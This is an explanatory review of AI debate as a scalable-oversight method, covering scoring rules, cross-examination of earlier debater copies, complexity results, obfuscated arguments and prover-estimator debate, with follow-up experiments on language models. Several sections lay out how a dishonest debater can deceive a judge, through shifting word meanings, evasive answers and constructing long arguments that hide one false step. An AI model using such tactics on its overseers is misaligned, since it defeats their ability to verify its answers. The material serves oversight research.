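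Allowing debaters to state probabilities required a new scoring rule. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever number is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

They replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they report the probability they actually believe. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true, but about 5.3 less when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the exaggerator would gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6. False confidence therefore lowers a debater's average score, as long as someone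 can eventually determine whether the claims were true.

Probabilities also let an honest debater reject an argument without knowing which part is wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater's case needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, but can't tell whether the mistake is in A or B. If it gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. The 2020 rules have debaters answer each question assuming that the answers already given by the debater who posed it are correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance and B no chance if A is true, so there is no chance that both are true.

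None of this stops a debater from changing what its words mean between rounds. For that, the team relied on cross-examination.

### Testing the rules against determined liars

The researchers also tried to find people who could beat the rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for volunteers who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters. She offered the honest debaters $30 an hour and asked them to commit, ideally, five or more hours a week for at least two months. She expected the honest side to win if it understood the answer and had practised a little. If the rules held up, she planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

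The judges were again online workers, but the team now screened them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real problems would still be difficult. Judges had five minutes to judge the final round. The team also added a "question-definer", who had no more physics ability than the judges and did not see the debate. This person could tell debaters what the wording of a problem meant, which kept debaters from spending their turns on ambiguities in the textbook.

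The 2020 update reports that dishonest debaters could often build arguments whose flaws neither side could find, a problem that the new rules did not solve. It doesn't give the share of debates that honest debaters won, with or without those rules. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. She believed that rule changes had fixed other problems, including ambiguity and debates that focused on the wrong point.

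Barnes had watched many of these debates, so her opinion is some evidence, but it can't show how much the duty to concede or challenge contributed, because the team also changed the judges, the time limit and other rules. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides herself. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) is one of the later studies that used clearer comparisons. It tested debate on a reading task against a baseline in which a single expert model argued for one answer. Isolating the effect of OpenAI's rule would require debates on the same questions, with similar debaters and judges, that differed only in whether debaters had to concede or challenge each objection.

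## Cross-examining an earlier copy of a debater

Even if a debater must concede or challenge every objection, it can wait to hear the objection before deciding what its original sentence meant. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem after they introduced recursion, because each round covered a small part of an argument and omitted much of the text that explained it. To address this, they let a debater question a copy of its opponent, restored to its state when it wrote the sentence.

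### One phrase with two meanings

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the count of two is correct (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime is 7, so the count of two is wrong. The total of five is wrong either way, but the debater can switch meanings, including 5 when questioned about the count of two and excluding it when questioned about the addition.

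More generally, a dishonest debater can argue that X is true and that X implies Y, where X is ambiguous. One reading of X is true but doesn't imply Y, and another implies Y but is false. When the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest debater says it meant the true reading. When the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater relies on the false reading. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, pretends to have meant a safer one.

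If X had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one its opponent meant. The physics debates were harder because ordinary phrases had many readings. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air bubble inside it. It might also mean either the volume below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" has two meanings, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. Any of these choices could determine whether a statement about displacement was correct.

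The 250-character limit kept debaters from settling every choice in advance. As long as two readings remain open, the dishonest debater can pick whichever one suits the latest challenge. A public record of its claims doesn't help much, because both readings fit the recorded words. The honest debater can try to explain that its opponent used a phrase differently two rounds ago, but judges found such explanations hard to follow, and Barnes and colleagues report that they did not work reliably.

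### How the questioning works

Instead of making an argument, a debater may write a question about an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, as it was right after writing it, answers the question. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The judge sees both, and who gave the answer.

The debater can ask several fresh copies, perhaps ten, the same question and choose which answer to show. The copies cannot communicate with each other. The questioning happens outside the main exchange, so the judge spends no time on questions that produce nothing useful.

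An earlier copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater went on to attack, so it can't choose its meaning to fit the attack. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using "greater than", "less than" and "equal to". The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater can then dispute the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two groups overlap.

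A language model, unlike a person, can be restored to an earlier state. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that a developer can run several copies of a model, or query one model after removing earlier debate messages from its context, the text it works from. To take a debater back to round two, the developer would delete everything after its statement in that round, along with any notes it had made since.

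A commenter on the OpenAI team's post compared debate to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the others ask questions to narrow it down. A cheat can avoid choosing a word and answer each question in whatever way leaves the most words possible. The answers never contradict each other, so a record of them would not expose the cheat. But if two copies of the cheat had to name the word separately, they would probably name different ones. The only safe strategy is to choose a word at the start and stick to it, as the rules require.

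### The iceberg in three cases

Barnes and colleagues work through an argument from one of their physics debates. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

The conclusion is wrong. The ice weighs practically the same without the air, so it still displaces the same amount of water. More of the ice is now below the waterline, but it only takes up the room the trapped air did.

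The honest debater asks an earlier copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice, then chooses its next move based on the answer.

If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the claim that displacement increases is true, so the honest debater quotes the answer and disputes the conclusion instead. Water spills over only if the total displacement rises, and the dishonest debater has said only that the ice's part of it rises.

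If the volume below the waterline rose, the water would spill over, so the honest debater disputes the claim that it rises. The air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water with the ice, and the volume below the waterline stays the same.

The copy may refuse to answer or say that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the copy's objection. If the copies keep avoiding the question, the honest debater can quote them to the judge as evidence that its opponent is being evasive.

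In the first two cases, the honest debater can tell from the answer where to attack, and the judge only has to follow one short objection. The third case is harder for the judge. "The iceberg's displacement" does have other meanings, so a copy that answers "neither" may be fairly objecting to a badly worded question. The judge has to decide whether the copy is being careful or difficult, and judges struggled with much the same decision in free-text debates.

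### Settle the details early or risk contradiction

A dishonest debater has two options under cross-examination. It can work out the details of its argument at the start so that all its copies give the same answers, but then the flaw is in a fixed place and the honest debater can target it directly. Or it can leave the details open and risk its copies contradicting each other, in which case the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

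Repeated questioning makes the second option dangerous. If each copy has a one in five chance of giving an inconvenient answer, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten copies will give one.

The rule therefore works as a broad form of precommitment. In the 2018 image game, the dishonest debater had to name one digit in advance. Under cross-examination, it has to be ready to commit to any detail its opponent might ask about, but it doesn't have to write out all those details and the judge doesn't have to read them. Barnes and colleagues add that debaters can use early questions to find claims they both accept, which the judge can then treat as true for the rest of the debate.

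A dishonest debater might try to avoid being caught by never saying anything definite. When asked whether it agrees with a claim C, a copy could reply that C is "framed in the wrong way" and isn't really true or false. Barnes and colleagues answer that the debater then shouldn't be able to use C to support its case. If it tries, the honest debater can show the judge that the copy declined to affirm C when asked.

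In the waterworks debate, the honest debater might ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater whether the pump was running when the power surge hit. If the copy replies that "running" is the wrong word for a machine with several operating states, the dishonest debater avoids contradicting the log. But it can no longer argue that the surge stopped a running pump, and without that claim it has not explained the failure.

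This answer is convincing when the dishonest debater's case depends on a specific claim and the judge can recognize that claim when it reappears. But a debater could decline to say that the pump was running and later say that it was "in service". The honest debater would then have to ask about the new phrase and show that it supports the same argument as the old one. Vagueness is also safer for a debater that only casts doubt on the other side than for one that has to explain something. The OpenAI rules reduced that advantage by requiring both debaters to present their own cases.

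Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably through some mixture of evasion and inconsistency. Questioning alone also won't expose a dishonest debater whose false account is complete and consistent. That debater loses only if the honest debater can find what is wrong with the account.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the rule. In Irving and colleagues' idealized setting from 2018, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A problem is in NEXP if someone given a solution could check it in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question. The solution itself can be exponentially long. If checking takes 2ⁿ steps, a question 50 symbols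 long could take about a quadrillion. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it contains a good deal more.

Cross-examination helps by dealing with the same kind of ambiguity as in the iceberg debate. In a dispute over the result of a very long computation, the dishonest debater claims a false result and describes the computer's memory at the halfway point. The honest debater picks a half that contains an error, and the dispute narrows to a single step, as it did with the primes.

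This works if a debater can write out the contents of the memory. If the contents are too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can only describe them loosely. This causes little trouble at first, because the starting point leads to exactly one halfway state and the false result requires a different one. The two states differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1), so the honest debater can ask for that bit and use the answer to choose a half.

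Two moves later, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all loosely described. A huge number of middle states fit some version of the beginning, and another huge number fit some version of the end. No middle state fits both, but the honest debater can't use a manageable number of questions to find out which half contains the error.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of any state of the computation. If, for each bit, the copies give the same answer more than half the time, the honest debater can argue as though its opponent had written down the entire computation before the debate began. It traces the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

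If the dishonest debater stands by its copies' usual answers at that point, the judge will see that the step is wrong. If it changes one of the bits instead, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater's copies from the start of the debate about that bit until one gives the usual answer, then shows the judge the contradiction.

### What the theoretical result assumes

The argument works only if both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computation. The honest debater must also know how its opponent's copies tend to answer, or it can't tell which half of the computation to dispute. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because the two debaters are copies of the same system and so "know everything the other knows".

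A commenter questioned that step because two identical systems with different jobs may spend their effort on different things. A reply suggested making the debaters share their internal activations, so that both would be outputs of one underlying model. This would give each debater access to the other's thinking, but it is a much stronger requirement than using two copies of a model.

The 2020 forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains what results of this kind mean. They assume a person who can reliably carry out any computation of moderate length and a model of unlimited ability that has found the best possible strategy. Someone who knew that the model had found that strategy could trust its answer to any problem in the class without necessarily being able to verify it.

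According to the post, versions of two other training proposals can, by the same standard, solve every problem that a computer can decide with no limit on time. No real machine could do this, so a high position in such a ranking is weak evidence that a method would work well with real models.

Commenters on that post disagreed about how much the ranking matters. One argued that if no physical machine can solve these problems efficiently, no machine will play the perfect strategies on which the safety arguments depend. Another replied that it is still useful to know what perfect play would produce, just as we trust a learning algorithm more if there is a proof that it would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power. The same commenter pointed out that complexity classes describe people poorly. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that becomes intractable at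 large sizes, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which complexity theory classes as easy.

The NEXP result gives a precise reason to think cross-examining copies helps when an argument is too long for the judge to read. But it doesn't show that a few questions will settle what an English phrase means, because two answers about a phrase can differ without contradicting each other as plainly as a 0 and a 1 do.

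### Cross-examination with limited debaters

Real debaters have limited computing power, and the NEXP result leaves open whether an honest debater could compute the winning strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the honest debater can win with little more work than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They also want the judge to do far less work than either debater. The judge can ask people about individual steps, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, but should need to only a few times.

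They define cross-examination as the right of the debaters and the judge to query independent copies of either debater that can't communicate. The judge may also read only selected parts of the debate.

Debaters can help a judge check a computation of T steps with or without cross-examination. Without it, they keep halving the disputed stretch until they reach a single step, and the judge's work grows roughly in proportion to S log T, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation, its opponent names the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. The judge's work then grows with l log T, where l is the length of one question to a human. For a million steps, log T is about 20 in base 2.

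The saving is large when the computation needs a lot of memory. In both protocols, the number of questions people must answer doesn't depend on the computation's length, T, and the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies to make random choices that neither debater can rig. In their example, debater A reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out studies with clear flaws, though people may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw. For each study, A states how likely a human rater is to find such a flaw, say 75%. The review then has to treat the study as flawed or not at random, with those odds.

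To make the choice, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other. If the result is 0.75 or below, the review treats the study as flawed. If the opposing debater, B, disputes the 75% estimate, it can stop the debate. The judge then asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

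However, the judge needs many more ratings if small errors in the individual probabilities can add up to a large error in the final answer. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to such errors. In the worst case, K grows with the number of steps, and the protocol no longer saves the judge any work.

In later theory, "cross-examination" mainly means pointing to a mistake. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the cross-examiner either accepts each probability the other debater states or stops the debate to dispute it. If the cross-examiner never stops the debate, the other debater wins. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step. The paper shows that, for a class of problems slightly broader than PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must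 read from the debate need grow only logarithmically with input size.

These results support one argument for cross-examination, that an opponent who knows where the mistake is can save the judge a great deal of reading. They provide less evidence about ambiguity, because a debater that has written out every step in 0s and 1s has no vague phrase to reinterpret. The protocols with limited debaters also work only when the debater can spell out its reasoning in steps that people could have checked themselves with enough time.

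### Problems with training and play

Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater needs its opponent to be unable to predict which meaning it will choose, but it also needs all its own copies to choose the same one. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. Any reasoning that leads both teammates to play rock can also occur to their opponents, who will play paper. If the teammates choose at random, they will match only a third of the time.

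Barnes and colleagues think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training might then produce strange behaviour that never settles. This would also make the NEXP result harder to apply, since it describes what happens when both sides play their best strategies. An honest debater is in a better position, because its copies can usually coordinate by telling the truth. But honest copies may still give different reasonable definitions of a word they used loosely.

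Honest debaters are therefore at risk too. A commenter on the OpenAI post worried that two honest copies might give different answers to abstruse questions far from the subject, as people do when asked about a tree falling in an empty forest. The risk is greater because the opponent can ask repeatedly and show only the most useful answer. If an honest copy gives an odd answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

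If the judge could ignore contradictions that have no bearing on the question, a dishonest debater caught in a real contradiction would also call it irrelevant, as another commenter noted. The judge would then have to work out how each detail fits into the argument, which cross-examination was supposed to make easier. Showing the judge how often the copies gave each answer would at least let the judge tell a rare slip from the lack of a settled view.

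Barnes and colleagues suggest that questioning might also give dishonest debaters new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ends in a draw. They give no example from their AI version of the rule. It is easier to see how this could happen in the versions they designed for people.

### Substitutes for copies in human debates

The OpenAI team's debaters were people, who can't be copied, so the team needed other rules that would create similar incentives. One method was to replay the debate from an earlier round. If a debater's answer to a question about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, they return to the round in which the debater made the statement. The debater confirms how they will answer the question, and the opponent can then choose different moves.

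Once a debate runs to the end without another surprise, each side has correctly predicted every answer it needed, so the debaters are in the same position as if they had committed to those answers from the start. But a losing debater could keep sending the debate back, and in the worst case the number of replays grows exponentially. Barnes and colleagues therefore relied on good faith. They considered this acceptable for practising with a rule they already had reason to trust, but such debates can't show how well the rule works against someone determined to abuse it.

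The other method uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. The debaters can write notes about what they mean, which both debaters can see but the judge can't. If a debater thinks its opponent has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, it can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner then comes back, reads the debate and notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from the person who saw less of it. If the guess is right, the challenger's team wins.

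A debater who has been adjusting its answers should be easy to catch, because its partner's answer won't show the same adjustments. But when the two answers are equally good, the guess is still right half the time. A commenter on the post pointed out that a team expecting to win only 20% of its debates could therefore raise its chances to 50% by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing.

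Another commenter called the flaw fatal, arguing that a challenge without grounds should have almost no chance of success. The commenter proposed yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning if the two teammates disagree. This removes the lucky guess, but teammates could agree to say yes to everything, so the challenger would have to word its questions so that a yes helped its own case. Yes-or-no questions also make it harder to ask a debater to define a term in its own words, and they are especially vulnerable to the obscure questions that honest teammates answer differently.

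Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team method when they described it. They say cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but don't report in how many debates it exposed a dishonest debater or wrongly damaged an honest one.

### Follow-up questions to language models

Two experiments from 2023 tested related ideas on language models much weaker than current ones. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri, Geva and colleagues had one model question another about a factual claim it had made. The examiner asked follow-up questions over several turns and looked for answers that conflicted with the claim. On four sets of factual questions, this detected false claims better than the other methods tested, often by a wide margin. But the false claims were ordinary mistakes, and the models being questioned were not trying to win and had no reason to prepare a consistent story.

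In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan, Mindermann and colleagues asked a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie, then gave its answers to a simple statistical classifier. They developed the classifier on a model instructed to lie, and it also worked on other models, including some trained to lie.

This method relies on models answering unrelated questions differently after a lie, rather than on contradictions, so in principle it could catch a debater whose story is consistent. A debater trained to win against this method might learn to answer as an honest one would. Neither experiment compared a model that had seen the later conversation with a copy that hadn't, so neither measured the benefit of restoring a debater to an earlier point.

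## When the flaw cannot be found: obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater that settles every detail of its argument in advance can survive cross-examination if the honest debater can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong but neither can feasibly find the faulty step.

### One false step among 1,024

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with an argument of 1,024 short steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is false. The judge can check any single step. As in the prime-counting debate, each round of recursion halves the part in dispute, so after ten rounds only one step remains.

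In the primes example, the honest debater could count the primes itself, so it always knew which half contained the error. Here it has to guess. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge could check more steps, but would need to check 922 to have a 90% chance of finding the false one. Deducting points each time a debater chooses where to continue makes things worse. At 0.05 points a choice, the honest debater would lose half a point for a chance of winning worth about a thousandth of a point.

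The honest debater can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 1,024 steps, and the judge has almost no way to tell the two situations apart, because every step in the sound argument is true and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. Accepting the complaint would let dishonest debaters defeat every long argument, while rejecting it would let obfuscated arguments win.

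Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can divide the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that this is false but can't say which range to search. The honest debater can give a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains a mistake that it can't locate.

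They don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if an opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. Obfuscation becomes a problem when the honest debater has no such explanation, or has one that the judge can't follow.

### How to build one

A dishonest debater can build an argument like this from logic alone. To defend a false claim F, it picks a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle. It then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. One of these assertions must be false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

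When the honest debater disputes the assertion that A is true, the dishonest debater brings in another uncertain claim, B. It asserts that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. It can defend the other assertion the same way. This gives four assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 possible endpoints with one false assertion among them. Because the debate follows a single path, the dishonest debater needs only ten uncertain claims.

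Barnes and Christiano suggest that a dishonest debater choose a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be important enough to help the case if assumed. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support its answer.

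### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano published example arguments from three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers to lower questions are meant to establish the answer above them. In one, two "yes" answers are meant to show that something speeds up. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without reading every question. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying.

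Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all arguments of that kind would distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two such arguments for comparison and reached about 30 questions in each before they had filled in half the tree. The two sides' largest disagreement about any single answer was between near certainty and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

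Such small differences matter because they compound over many steps. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% a step, it has a 29% chance. A judge who can't tell 96% from 99% can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

The judge also cannot require debaters to give the reasoning that convinced them. A physicist may recognize the right answer after solving many similar problems, but need a much longer argument to persuade someone without that experience. A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may only have a feeling that one approach makes a problem messy and another makes it cleaner, and that such a feeling is hard to defend in a debate.

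These examples show that the tactic is possible, but the researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, and they don't report how often the tactic won. Still, it changed what they expected from debate. They concluded that unless debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can essentially establish only what a debater can verify by setting out the whole argument.

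### Putting a number on doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the objecting debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover (Alice in the paper), answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into parts. The other, the estimator (Bob), says how likely each part is to be true. Either debater may be dishonest.

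Alice answers first, and Bob then states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Each later round concerns one claim to which Bob has already given a probability. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims and states how they depend on one another, much as debaters could under OpenAI's 2020 rules.

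A random draw from Bob's probabilities then marks each sub-claim true or false, and an agreed rule determines what this implies for the original claim. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The scoring is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice then picks one of the sub-claims for the next round. In the final round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard of comparison.

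Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into two parts that must both be true, and Bob gives each part an 80% chance, independent of the other. Together they have a 64% chance, which is 26 percentage points below his original estimate. Alice gains 0.26 points on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. If she had said that 90% was too low, she would have lost the same amount.

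Now suppose Alice is dishonest and uses the argument with one false step among 1,024. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so he gives it no chance of being true. When Alice splits the argument in half, he says exactly one half contains the flaw and gives each half a 50% chance of being sound. After ten rounds, he gives the remaining step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true.

If Alice predicts that this probability is too low, she almost always wins, but gains only 1/1,024 of a point. In the rare case that the step is false, she loses 1,023/1,024 of a point, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would have to know where the flaw is, and she doesn't. When neither side can find the mistake, Alice loses under this protocol, whereas Bob lost under the older ones.

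Alice also earns a small opening reward if her answer matches a yes or no drawn at random from Bob's first probability. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob gets this reward every time, while the dishonest Alice in the example never does. The reward therefore pushes training towards correct answers.

Doubt is rarely spread so evenly in real arguments, and Bob may find good probabilities much harder to choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose errors she can't exploit by more than a small amount on average, and who needs only modestly more computation than she does. The extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. The factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few sub-claims. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody could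 do in practice. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

### What stability requires

An estimator who can win by spreading doubt could also use this tactic against an honest prover. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 1,024 parts, all necessary, and a dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false. He gives each part a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. Each estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, but together the estimates imply that a true conclusion is certainly false. Alice can expose only an error of that size, whichever part she picks.

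The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. If Bob's probability for each part is off by no more than ε, his probability for the conclusion must be off by no more than ρ times ε, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its parts. For a claim that needs all 1,024 parts to be true, ρ is 1,024. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

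Stability limits how fast Bob can shrink his error as the debate goes deeper. To support a false number for a claim, he must give a number for at least one of its parts that is off by at least 1/ρ as much. Each round carries ρ times the weight of the one before, so the smaller error is penalized just as much. Eventually he must either contradict his earlier number or give the human judge a wrong one.

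An honest prover needs to find only one stable way to make its case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests that the code is probably correct even if one test proves little. But some correct arguments have no stable version that the prover can find, and an honest prover with such an argument loses on average. Mathematical proofs are an obvious worry because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims as proofs that software can check, and use this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

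Even with stability, the difference in reward between telling the truth and lying shrinks as debates get deeper. It shrinks in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, so training may need around ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. If the debaters halve our 1,024-step argument at each level, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so training may again need around 1,024 debates. The protocol makes honest doubt a good strategy for Bob, but it doesn't make a single hidden error in a long chain easy to find.

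An earlier version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version fixes the error. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the work on a forum, Barnes replied that the technical work had impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

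### How a probability binds a debater

Bob never says that a claim is true or false, but the probability he gives it is still a commitment. It stays on record, and in the next round it is compared with the probability implied by his numbers for the claim's parts. He may change his mind, but he is penalized for the difference if Alice predicted its direction. Software can calculate the penalty, so no judge has to recognize a contradiction in the text.

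This discourages vague complaints. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater could say that a sound argument had a flaw somewhere without giving any details. Here, it has to say how likely the flaw is and divide that doubt among the argument's parts, and it can't later drop the doubt without a penalty.

Alice is committed in a different way, because she has to keep her answer and the split she proposes determines what the debate can examine. In the final round, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate gives the judge the basic facts to assess. Like cross-examination, this stops her from adjusting those facts to suit the path the debate took.

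But neither debater's numbers prevent a word from changing meaning between sub-claims. Alice might use "running" in one sub-claim for a pump whose motor is turning and in another for a pump that is moving water. Each sub-claim could be true on its own and the conclusion still false. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that human judges who see only the final sub-claims might miss such a change. Cross-examination penalizes this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols can combine the two, but someone would still have to show that the guarantees hold for the combined version.

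### Training language models on the protocol

The guarantees describe what happens when Bob responds well to whatever Alice does. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models could learn to play this way. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into sub-claims, the estimator gave them probabilities, and the prover chose where to continue.

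Both debaters started as Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, a very small language model. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim. Training lasted up to 100 rounds of updates, with three debates on each question. After every round, the estimator was trained to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the stronger models' verdicts. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning only after every fifth round, to give the estimator time to adapt.

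Neither debater improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its probability errors fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of the prover's divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, which suggests that the prover had barely learned anything. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, with prover rewards near zero. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

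In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. Guan and Hou think these failures reinforced each other. Poor sub-claims made the stronger models' verdicts noisy, so the estimator learned little from them, and its erratic estimates gave the prover no clear reward signal.

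They conclude that the problem is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence is too limited to support such a general claim. The one-billion-parameter prover was updated only every fifth round, or at most 20 times in 100 rounds, so it's unsurprising that it changed little. The models also struggled to produce coherent sub-claims, which more capable models might do better.

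The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They propose first training the estimator on clean sub-claims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the two debaters adapt to each other. Their results do show that setting the rewards roughly as the theory recommends doesn't guarantee that models will learn the intended behaviour. The estimator failed even though it received verdicts on its sub-claims during training, and such verdicts would be hard to supply for questions that people can't answer.

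### Checking at random, question by question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a newer protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. It goes back to having Alice commit to a definite answer for every sub-claim. At each level, she splits the current claim into parts and marks each one true or false. She loses at once if these answers don't imply the one she gave for the claim itself.

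Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities set by the calculation, and the debate continues there. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

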